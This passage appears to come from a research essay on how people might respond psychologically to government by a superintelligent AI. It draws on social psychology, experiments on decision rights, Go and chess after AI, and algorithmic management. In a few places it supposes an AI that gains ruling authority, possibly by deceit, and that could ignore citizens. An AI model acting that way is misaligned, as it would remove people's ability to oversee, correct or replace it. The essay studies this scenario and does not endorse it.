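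How stable the ranking seems would probably change over time. In the early years, people would remember human government and could easily imagine returning to it. The theory suggests that people would organise resistance then, especially if the AI had gained its authority by deceit or through a handful of companies. People would also judge the AI's legitimacy by how fairly it seemed to make decisions. Later, if the AI was far more capable and nobody could picture an alternative, more people would turn to social creativity.

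Tajfel and Turner observed that subordinate groups can compete more fiercely with each other than with the dominant group, and gave the racism of poor whites as an example. *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged* (Caricati and Owuamalam, 2020) argues that groups in the middle of a hierarchy may support it because they are at least better off than someone else. It cites a study in which nurses were more likely to defend the ranking of hospital professions when they could compare themselves with healthcare assistants. An AI at the top would put every human group in the middle or at the bottom, so people might accept its rule partly because they could still look down on other groups.

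### Do the disadvantaged defend the system?

According to social identity theory, people accept a lower position when they see no better option. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji went further in 1994, proposing that people actively want to believe their society is fair. In *A quarter century of system justification theory*, Jost (2019) explains that they wanted to understand why people sometimes hold low opinions of their own group or oppose policies that would help them. Their theory holds that believing in the system makes life feel less uncertain and threatening, and getting along with others easier.

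This motive fits the self-interest of people at the top but conflicts with that of people at the bottom, because thinking well of the system means accepting a poor view of themselves or their group. In 2003, Jost and three colleagues argued that disadvantaged people may resolve this conflict by defending the system even more strongly than advantaged people do, an idea known as the status-legitimacy hypothesis. If it is correct, the man with the damaged back might trust the AI that refused his claim more than a rich neighbour does.

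Most of the evidence is against the hypothesis that low-status groups see the social system as more legitimate than high-status groups do. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested it with data on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, low-status groups saw the system as less legitimate, or there was practically no difference. The hypothesis also implies a stronger effect in countries with more civil liberties, where people have more reason to feel responsible for putting up with their position, but Brandt found little sign of this.

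Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, then surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries, using the ladder on which people mark their own standing. On a scale from 0 to 100, people on the top rung rated the system about 15 points more legitimate than people on the bottom rung did. The researchers looked for circumstances that might reverse this, such as high inequality or low self-esteem, and found none. Most of the participants were university students, who placed themselves on the sixth rung on average, so the survey provides little evidence about people who are really badly off. Brandt's earlier test avoids that problem because it used representative samples.

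A few surveys do support the hypothesis. In New Zealand, Asians and Pacific Islanders rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did. But these two groups did not support the political system as a whole any more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least.

Disadvantaged people may still defend the system, but these results show that they seldom defend it more than everyone else does. Jost's review also describes evidence about dependence rather than status. People who felt more dependent on the government, the police or their university trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it. In one experiment, people who had thought hard about feeling powerless became more likely to excuse racial disparities in criminal sentencing. This evidence may be more relevant to AI rule than the surveys, because people could be extremely dependent on an AI system whatever their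 status. Jost also counts at least 38 experiments in which criticism of a society, or a threat to it, made people defend it. These experiments suggest that the first critics of an AI government might make it more popular for a while.

### Accepting a fact or defending it

Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, accept that disadvantaged people sometimes support the system, but see no need for a special motive to explain it. They set out eight other explanations, based on people's wish to see society accurately and to think well of their group. For example, the secretaries in a company may agree that the directors rank above them, and even that the pay gap is fair, without wanting this arrangement to continue. Members of a low-ranking group may also support a system because they hope it will let their group rise, or because they identify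 with a larger group, such as the nation, that includes higher-ranking people.

The two theories make different predictions about people who identify strongly with their low-ranking group. If supporting the system means going against the group, as Jost believes, these people should support it less. Most of Rubin and colleagues' explanations imply that they should support it more. In the 30-country survey, low-status people who identified more with their social class did see the system as more legitimate. Rubin and colleagues also cite a study of 590 African Americans with experience of the criminal justice system, in which those from more close-knit neighbourhoods saw that system as more legitimate. However, living in a close-knit neighbourhood is only a rough stand-in for identifying with one's race. The debate has continued, and Rubin and colleagues reply to further criticism from Jost's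 side in *Social identity explanations of system justification*.

This test would be less useful under AI rule. Hope that the group will rise would not be a good reason to support a permanent superior, and people might not feel that they and the AI belonged to one nation. Accuracy would then be a likelier explanation, meaning that people agree the AI makes better decisions because it does. But accuracy is the only one of the eight explanations for which Rubin and colleagues also expect people who identify strongly with their group to support the system less. A survey that found this result among people living under AI would therefore fit both theories.

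It would be more informative to see how people respond when a workable alternative appears. Those who had only been acknowledging the AI's authority as a fact should lose interest in it fairly quickly, while those who needed to believe in the system should argue against the alternative, even though this would leave them somewhat worse off.

### Resentment and lost freedoms

During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that American military policemen were happier with their chances of promotion than men in the air corps, who were promoted far more often. The usual explanation is that a policeman who had not been promoted knew few men who had, while an airman who had been passed over knew many. Social scientists call the airman's resentment relative deprivation. In 1966, W. G. Runciman defined a person as relatively deprived of something when they lack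 it, see that others have it, want it, and think it feasible to have it.

In 2012, Heather Smith and colleagues pooled 210 studies of relative deprivation, covering 186,073 people. Relative deprivation's links with protest, deviant behaviour and poor health were often weak and inconsistent. The links were stronger in studies that asked whether people felt angry or resentful as well as whether they were worse off. They were also stronger when the deprivation and the outcome both concerned the individual or both concerned the group, for example when researchers used people's sense that their group was deprived to predict what they did on its behalf.

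Runciman's last condition may matter most under AI. Hardly anyone would think it feasible to have a superintelligent system's authority, so by his definition few people would feel deprived of it, but they would feel deprived of what other people had. The refused claimant might be less angry with the AI than with a man down the road who has a similar back injury and gets the benefit. People might also put up with an AI's rank but resent the shareholders who profited from it, or a neighbouring country that had kept its human veto.

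Reactance requires no comparison with other people. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, they want it more and try to get it back. After Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, researchers found that shoppers there rated them as more effective than did shoppers in Tampa, where they were still on sale. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that some people might react this way to AI systems that look after them but also watch and restrict them, although others may come to see closeness to AI as normal.

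Because reactance concerns freedoms that people think they have, it should be strongest in the generation that loses them. Children who had never known a human judge would have less to react against. Even adults might not resist for long if they saw no way out. Jost cites several experiments in which people accepted limits on their freedom more readily when the limits seemed inescapable.

People can react badly to AI even when it takes away none of their freedom. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), people found help from an AI more threatening than help from a human colleague, even when they had asked for it. The paper suggests that the norm of returning favours, which normally makes help easier to accept, does not fully apply to AI. A colleague may later need help in return, but an AI ruler presumably never would.

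*Suspicious of AI?*, an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, provides similar evidence. People saw highly autonomous AI as a greater threat to society than less autonomous AI, which made them more likely to believe in conspiracies about it. They saw less threat and were less suspicious when the AI and people depended on each other. This indirect effect, through perceived threat, was about twice as large as the one for autonomy. A superintelligent government would be highly autonomous and might not depend on people at all.

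### Does losing control make people want a ruler?

Someone who feels powerless might also look for a stronger authority to rely on. In 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed a theory of compensatory control, in which people who lose their sense of control over their own lives make up for it by believing more firmly that something else, such as God or the government, is in charge. In one of their experiments, people who recalled an event they could not control expressed more belief in a God who controls events than people who recalled one they could.

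Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated that experiment in 2018 with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, after publishing their plan. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God, and the data favoured no effect. The study did not test support for government, so that part of the theory could still be right, but the failed replication is a reason to be wary of other experiments that use recalled memories to change people's sense of control.

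One of these is in *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, by Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues, which applied the theory to machines in three experiments with 1,128 people. Dolan (2026), in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, describes each experiment. In the first, 270 people read either an article about robots replacing human workers or one dismissing robots as a fad. Those who read about replacement felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred hierarchy more strongly.

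The second experiment, with 400 people, used the same articles and then asked half the participants to write about a time when they had been in control and the other half to write about an everyday routine. The threatening article increased preference for hierarchy only among those who had written about the routine. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a loss of control causes the effect, but it relies on a memory task much like the one in the experiment that failed to replicate.

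In the third study, 458 people watched videos of robots that either succeeded at tasks such as opening doors or struggled with them. They then read an essay that described society either as well prepared for AI, with sound laws, or as disordered and unprepared. Seeing capable robots increased preference for hierarchy only among people who had read about a disordered society. Yu concludes that a stable system for governing robots could prevent the effect.

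All the participants were Chinese, and Yu points out that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of hierarchy. The experiments also measured whether people liked clear ranks among humans, for example at work, not whether they would like an AI at the top. Still, they raise the possibility that if anxious people began to favour stricter bosses, AI would make human societies less equal well before it governed any of them.

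If compensatory control does extend to AI rulers, people who had lost control of their lives to an AI might respond by trusting it more. This would probably depend on how orderly the AI seemed. Justin Friesen found that threatening people's sense of control made them prefer hierarchy in business settings, but that the effect reversed when he described the hierarchy as unstructured. People's need for order might therefore not lead them to put more trust in an AI whose rules changed overnight.

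Group-based control theory makes nearly the opposite prediction, that people who feel powerless as individuals will turn to groups that can act on their behalf, such as a union or a nation. In *To change, but not to preserve!*, threatening people's sense of control made them conform more to their group's norms when those norms favoured change, but not when they favoured the status quo. If that result is the better guide, an AI that left individuals feeling powerless would make it easier for its opponents to recruit them.

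### Telling the theories apart

A calm population under AI rule would be consistent with nearly all of these theories. Researchers would learn more from watching how people responded when conditions changed, for example when a workable alternative appeared or when a generation grew up that had never known human government.

| Theory | What it predicts under AI rule | What would support it over the others |
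|---|---|---|
| Social identity theory | People take pride in what AI lacks; they organise against it if its rule seems both illegitimate and replaceable | Protest grows when an alternative appears, even though nobody's treatment has got worse |
| System justification theory | People who depend on the AI come to believe its rule is fair and defend it | Dependent people make sacrifices to defend the AI against an alternative that would benefit them |
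| Rubin and colleagues' rival account | People acknowledge that the AI ranks higher, or support it where this helps their group | Support fades once an alternative would serve the group better |
| Relative deprivation | People resent other people who do better under the AI more than they resent the AI | Anger follows gaps between human groups and ignores the AI's growing lead |
| Reactance | People fight hardest for freedoms they remember having | People born under AI rule resist less than their parents do under the same rules |
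| Compensatory control | People who feel powerless put their trust in an orderly AI | A loss of personal control increases support for a predictable AI but not for an erratic one |
| Group-based control | People who feel powerless turn to human groups that can act | A loss of personal control increases membership of unions and protest movements |

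## How much do people value having a say in decisions?

People may want a say in a decision because they expect a better result for themselves, or because they value having a say for its own sake. Economists call these the instrumental and intrinsic value of a decision right. A tenant who insists on choosing her own boiler may think her landlord would buy a bad one, or she may just not want anyone else to choose. If people value having a say only for its results, they would lose little by giving it up to an AI that produced better ones, but if they also value it for its own sake, they would lose something however well the AI governed.

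### Putting a price on control

It is hard to tell whether people value making decisions for its own sake, because someone who refuses to delegate may only distrust the other person's judgment or dislike risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate these motives. The experiment paired each participant with an agent, and one of the two would choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost the decider money but made success more likely. The participant first stated how much effort she would make if she kept the decision, then the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand it over. At exactly that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

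Each option amounts to a lottery, with known chances of known payoffs. Later in the session, the researchers offered participants the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and asked what certain sum they would consider as good as each. That sum is the lottery's certainty equivalent, or CE. The intrinsic value of the decision right is then

V = CE(handing over at the minimum effort) − CE(keeping the decision).

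V would be zero for someone who cared only about money. Dislike of risk can't explain a positive V, because the same person priced both lotteries. On average, the lottery from handing over control was worth about 17 per cent more than the lottery from keeping it, so people demanded that much extra before they would let someone else decide. The premium was higher when more money was at stake and when the agent's interests were close to the participant's own. The second result suggests that people would not gladly give up control just because an AI's goals matched theirs.

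Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much people will pay to depend on themselves rather than on someone else. Before taking a quiz, participants looked at their own questions and a partner's, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they got a particular question right and one that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. If participants had wanted only to maximise their earnings, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, giving up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the 56.4 per cent figure is based on participants' own estimates, which already include any overconfidence.

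Participants varied a lot around this average. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens and colleagues reported that the most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some people preferred to depend on their partner.

These premiums are modest. If they carried over to AI, the average participant would hand over a decision once the AI could do about a fifth better than they could, which a superintelligent system might easily do. But the participants gave up only small decisions for a few minutes, and nobody has measured what people would demand for giving up large ones for life.

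A little influence may also satisfy people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly change the result. An AI government could easily give people that much influence.

### Rules people have voted for

Most government decisions are collective, and one person's vote hardly ever changes them. Voting may still affect how people behave afterwards. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested this with 276 students at Brown University, who played a game in pairs drawn from groups of four. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. Players therefore earned more by not cooperating, whatever their partner did,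 and by the tenth round only about 7 per cent of students cooperated.

Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48, so that a player would earn more by cooperating if the other player did too. The computer randomly selected whether to count a group's votes. If the votes weren't counted, it randomly either imposed the fine or left the game unchanged. The students then learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied.

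Groups that adopt a fine probably contain more cooperative people to begin with, so the researchers compared students who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had adopted it, and 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent, so adopting the fine by vote did not make its opponents more cooperative, at least initially. If a country approved AI rule by referendum, the vote might similarly make supporters more cooperative without reconciling opponents to the result.

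The effect also seems to depend on people needing one another's cooperation. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in the original data using a different method. They then ran an experiment in which students added up numbers alone, and some groups voted on whether to be paid for each correct answer. Students worked no harder when their group had chosen the payment scheme. One possible reason is that a vote for the fine reassures people that others will cooperate, which they don't need when they work alone. An AI that reliably caught cheats could provide that reassurance without a vote.

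Any benefit of voting on a rule may not extend to people who inherit it. In *Inherited Institutions*, a second generation of participants took over a rule from the first, and they cooperated no more when the first generation had voted for it than when it had been imposed at random. Children born after a referendum on government by AI would similarly inherit a decision they had not voted on.

Groups don't always choose well. Nearly half of the Brown students voted against the fine, although it made cooperation possible. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of such experiments, finds that people tend to cooperate more under rules they have chosen, but many groups fail to adopt a useful rule and then often do badly. The survey therefore doesn't conclude that letting people choose rules works better overall than imposing rules on them.

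### Influence or good results?

Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, usually through elections, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems successfully (Engel 2026, *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In Engel's account, a democratic government must also be open to change, including the possibility of losing office. An AI government that nobody could remove would have to rely mostly on its results for legitimacy.

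Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, compared the two sources in an experiment that did not involve AI. The 98 participants, in Trento, Italy, were mostly students. They earned 100 units by moving sliders on a screen. The researchers asked them to pay 30 in tax and made clear that nobody would check. The money would go to public bodies from a list of ten, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority. A random draw picked the recipient by default, but participants could pay to switch to a system in which their preferences helped decide.

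On average, participants paid 4.3 units of tax when a random draw decided where the money went, 8.2 when the most popular body got everything, and 11.5 when the money was divided in proportion to each body's support. They would also pay between 4 and 5 units to avoid the random draw. But most participants wanted influence for what it would get them, since this willingness to pay came mostly from people who expected to approve of the popular choices. Someone who approved of none of the expected favourites would have paid only about 1 unit, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

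Engel and colleagues also concluded that participation had a smaller, independent effect, because taxes rose just as much under the voting systems after they controlled for whether participants liked the expected favourites. But every participant made a choice under every system, so controlling for a fixed difference between participants could not have changed the estimate. The experiment also compared voting with a lottery, so it can't show how people would feel about losing influence to a ruler that chose well.

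Other studies have found similar results. Engel and colleagues describe one in which Sveinung Arnesen told participants that they had a say in whether a sum of money went to one of them or to charity. Whether they found the decision acceptable depended only on whether they liked it. In a series of studies by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, people's acceptance of political decisions depended mainly on how the decisions affected them. Yet when Esaiasson's team had school classes decide how to spend some money, pupils rated direct participation as the fairest method. People may recognise a fair procedure without becoming much more willing to accept a result they dislike.

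### Are people with more votes happier?

Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law, which lets researchers study the value of having a say outside the laboratory. In a 2000 study of some 6,000 residents, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people in cantons with stronger direct democracy were more satisfied with their lives. The link was weaker among foreign residents, who benefit from the same policies but cannot vote. Frey and Stutzer concluded that citizens gain from the right to take part, which they called procedural utility, as well as from any better policies that direct democracy produces.

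David Dorn and colleagues challenged this in 2008, finding no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they took language and religion into account. Direct democracy is stronger in German-speaking cantons than in French-speaking ones, and German speakers tend to report higher life satisfaction. Because there are only 26 cantons and their institutions follow the language border so closely, the effect of voting is very hard to separate from that of culture. The Swiss evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that people would become unhappy just because they could no longer vote on policy.

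### Being heard and treated fairly

People without a vote can still care about how an authority treats them. Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was made, emphasises voice (a chance to put one's case), respect, and neutrality (applying the same rules to everyone without bias).

In 1990, the psychologist E. Allan Lind, with Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, tested whether having a say matters to people even when it can't change the decision. An experimenter set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion beforehand, some only after the experimenter had announced the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the target still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke. People seem to value having a say both for its influence on the decision and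 for its own sake.

Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether officials treated them fairly than on whether they got what they wanted. However, Tyler relied on people's own reports of their law-breaking, and the police may be politer to people who already respect them, which could partly explain the link between fair treatment and legitimacy.

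Field experiments avoid the second problem, but their results are mixed. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to either the usual procedure or a script in which officers explained the test, invited drivers' views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script rated the police fairer, though only about one driver in eight returned the survey. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied with how the police had treated them. Problems in how the police carried out the experiment may partly explain this.

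David Weisburd and colleagues reported a larger trial in 2022, covering 120 high-crime areas in three American cities. In the areas where officers received intensive training in procedural justice, they behaved more respectfully and made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by about 14 per cent relative to the other areas. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but did not see the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment can clearly improve an encounter, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes people accept an institution's right to rule.

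### Could an AI offer a voice without giving up power?

An AI could easily provide much of what this research recommends, including things few human officials have time for. When the man with the damaged back appealed, it could listen for as long as he wanted to talk, repeat his case accurately and explain which rule had led to the decision against him.

Neutrality would be harder to achieve than it looks, because a system can consistently apply a rule that isn't neutral. Engel describes tests in which four language models decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In two of the three dilemmas, one model rarely chose the sacrifice, while the other three often did. Some models barely changed their answers when told to follow a different moral theory. Newer models may behave differently, but by choosing one system over another, a government could still settle moral questions that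 citizens had never discussed.

Lind and Tyler proposed that people care about respectful treatment because it shows that they are valued members of their group. A judge's courtesy can show this because the judge belongs to the same community and could have been rude. An AI may belong to no human group, and if it is polite to everyone, people learn little about their standing from its politeness. They may still respond to that politeness as they would to a person's, and experiments on AI in public services can help test whether they do.

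Having a say may also satisfy people less over time if it never changes anything. Lind's students spoke up only once, but people living under AI would have decades to notice whether anyone ever won an appeal. A partial improvement can even make people less cooperative. Engel and colleagues cite research in which Chinese taxpayers became less willing to comply after hearing that local representatives had become more responsive, probably because the news reminded them how limited that responsiveness still was.

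An AI could let what people say affect its decisions without sharing power over the rules. If it regularly reversed refusals when given good medical evidence, the man would have real influence over his own case, though none over what counted as a disability. It could also ask people how to spend public money and act on their answers. *Voice and Punishment*, an online experiment in 50 countries, found that people said they were more willing to pay tax when they could tell the government how they wanted the money spent. The AI could still stop listening, and some philosophers would say that this alone makes people unfree.

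It might also have less reason to listen than human governments do. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* that a government can expect people to pay taxes, enlist and help solve local problems more willingly if they see it as legitimate. Human governments need that goodwill because they can't watch everyone. Engel expects AI to make checking compliance much cheaper and enforcement, in some areas, nearly perfect. A government that could detect almost every unpaid tax bill would depend less on its citizens' goodwill, so it would lose less by ignoring their views.

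## What has happened where AI already outperforms or manages people?

Professional Go players have ranked below AI since March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo's successors can beat any human player but have no authority over them. The software that directs couriers and warehouse workers can't carry parcels, but it can cut off their pay. Comparing these groups gives some idea of whether it is worse to rank below an AI or to take orders from one.

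### Go after AlphaGo

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. According to CNN (2019), he said that even if he became the best human player, he would not be at the top. Gizmodo gives another reason, a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association over membership fees. But in 2024 he said that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing", according to The Decoder, and Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he had stopped enjoying the game.

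Lee's reaction fits Marr and Thau's finding that losing status hurts high-status people most, but he is one man, and most professionals kept playing. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later*, a piece for Google's blog, that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match.

The professionals who stayed also got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's top-ranked move, and counted a smaller gap as a better decision. Decision quality improved little over the first 66 years but rose sharply after 2016.

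Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Players can't have improved only by memorising the program's answers, because quality also rose among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose after move 20 too, by which point almost every game has reached a position that no earlier game contained.

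At the same time, openings have become more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard eight-move sequences that players use in the corners of the board. Before 2017, the four most popular sequences made up 8 to 13 per cent of those played. This share rose to as much as 37 per cent soon after strong programs became publicly available. A common measure of concentration, the sum of each sequence's squared share, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20. The best players converged most. Professionals now spend less time on these openings and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare with a program.

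*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found only a modest and short-lived disruption from AI in 118,348 games going back to 1600. Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from what each one measured. Beheim looked at the first two moves, which leave less room for change than an eight-move sequence. He also found that many small groups of players had merged into a few large ones as variety declined, so AI may not be the only cause of the decline.

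Match rates can exaggerate how much Go players copy AI. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices over 37 per cent of the time. But the researchers Shin et al. found a match for about 40 per cent of the moves in their data, many of which were played decades before the AI program existed.

Professionals also play more complicated games than they used to. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) treats groups of stones and disputed areas as a network, with stronger links where a new stone would shift control of both. It summarises each position by the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board. In professional games, this measure was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began rising after 2008,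 when much weaker programs were appearing. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Players still make more mistakes when there are more fights on the board, so they have learned to enter positions they can't fully handle.

None of this shows whether players are happy, because the studies measured moves and have no later moves from people who, like Lee, quit. Research on other creative work gives some grounds for concern. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that people rate their own creative abilities lower when they work with AI. Yet professional Go players have kept playing for a decade with no prospect of catching up. According to Kim in *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee has lost to AI even with a two-stone head start, and barely won when he had unlimited time and the program had 20 seconds.

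### Chess and mathematics

Chess players have had longer to get used to being outperformed by machines. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and remained the top-rated human until he retired in 2005. In December 2022 the website Chess.com passed 100 million members. Tournaments ban computer help and punish players who use it, which keeps the human ranking separate from the machines'.

Complaints about sameness are common in chess too. In a survey for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened players' styles. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped players by how much AI feedback they had received, and found less variety of openings in the groups with more feedback (a correlation of −0.59). Natural experiments based on changes to the feedback feature gave similar results. Although players may have lost some of their individuality,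 people still watch chess and play against each other.

Mathematicians may find it harder than chess players to protect what they do. People can enjoy a chess game that a machine would have played better, but once a theorem has been proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it. AI began settling famous open problems only in 2026, so nobody knows yet how mathematicians will feel after ten years of it. Some may be content to choose the questions and explain the answers. But mathematicians build careers on new results, so new doctoral students have more at stake than established professors.

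### When software gives the orders

Workers under algorithmic management may have to obey software they distrust. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a program which only recommends how to divide work can gain authority without becoming more capable. An employer only has to apply its recommendations by default and require employees to justify overriding them.

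Uber drivers can choose their hours, but the company's software sets their fares and offers them trips. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford published an analysis of 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data-protection law to obtain their records. After Uber introduced a more variable pricing system in 2023, drivers' average earnings fell from about £22 an hour to £19, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal, and drivers spent longer waiting for work. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most. But the study compares drivers' pay at the same company over time, which makes it more informative than a single survey.

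In 2018, Thor Berger and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Uber drivers in London, with the company's cooperation. The drivers reported higher life satisfaction than other London workers, but also more anxiety. Many had chosen the job because they valued flexible hours. People who dislike taking orders from an app would probably not have signed up, or would have quit before the survey.

There is more research on electronic monitoring. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, covering 23,461 people, in a meta-analysis published in 2022. Monitoring had a small correlation with stress (0.11) and almost none with performance. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive. Most of this monitoring gave information to a human boss, so these correlations may not apply to software that acts on what it records.

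In warehouses, physical strain may matter more than how workers feel about the software. Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in the United States in 2023, and 41 per cent said they had been injured there. They recruited through social media, which could have attracted people with a grievance. Gordon Burtch and colleagues used injury records and reported in 2025 that Amazon's robotic warehouses had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones but 77 per cent more minor ones. The robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting and leave people with faster, more repetitive work, which would presumably cause as many injuries if a human manager set the same pace.

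To test whether the software itself is the problem, Bing Bai and colleagues kept the work the same and changed only who gave the orders. In their 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, half the workers received their lists of goods to collect from a machine and half from a person, although the same rule produced both sets of lists. Workers who got their lists from the machine considered the process much fairer, by about one standard deviation, and collected goods 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. Workers may have suspected the person of having favourites.

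Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found nearly the opposite in four experiments published in 2024. People who thought an algorithm was monitoring and evaluating them generally felt less autonomy than people who thought a human was, and they criticised the monitoring more. They also did worse at generating ideas. In the last experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre and were less inclined to resist the algorithm if its purpose was to help them improve rather than to judge them. Since the warehouse machine assigned tasks while this algorithm evaluated people, people may be quite willing to let software divide up the work but object to it rating their performance.

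Workers do resist. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told a local television station that they switched off their apps together, waited for the software to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then switched them back on. Deliveroo couriers in London struck in 2016 over a new pay scheme, and the company agreed not to force it on them. Both tactics worked because the companies needed people to drive and cycle, whereas a company with self-driving cars could have ignored the airport drivers.

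### Do people obey an AI?

Workers who follow an app's instructions may only be protecting their pay, a motive that laboratory experiments remove. In 2013, Derek Cormier and colleagues asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a task they designed to be very dull. When people tried to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot told them to continue. Under the human experimenter, 86 per cent kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent under the robot.

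Participants obeyed more often in a study with a more disturbing task. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues used a version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believe they are giving another person electric shocks. In 2023 they reported that 90 per cent of participants pressed every switch a robot told them to press, the same share the research group had found with a human experimenter in 2017. Participants in both studies had come to a university laboratory, so those who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the scientists who put it there.

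In four experiments with 1,701 people, Lukas Lanz and colleagues found that participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seems to be partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. If the finding carries over to government, officials might be somewhat more likely to refuse a cruel order from an AI than from a minister. This would be a safeguard only while the AI needed officials to carry out its orders.

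An AI's apparent gender also affects how people judge it. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams worked under managers labelled as human or AI, and as male, female or neither. Participants who had not won an award judged AI managers presented as female especially harshly. People evidently applied their prejudices about human bosses to AI ones. An AI government would probably face some resentment unrelated to how it governed.

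### Relying on AI for a skill

A population that handed its decisions to AI might lose the ability to take them back. The best-known evidence that this can happen quickly comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

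Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In randomised trials, using the AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. If the Polish result is right, working with the AI also lowers doctors' detection by about six points when it is off.

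The finding that detection fell may not be right. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the before and after periods, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The study included only 19 doctors, and detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

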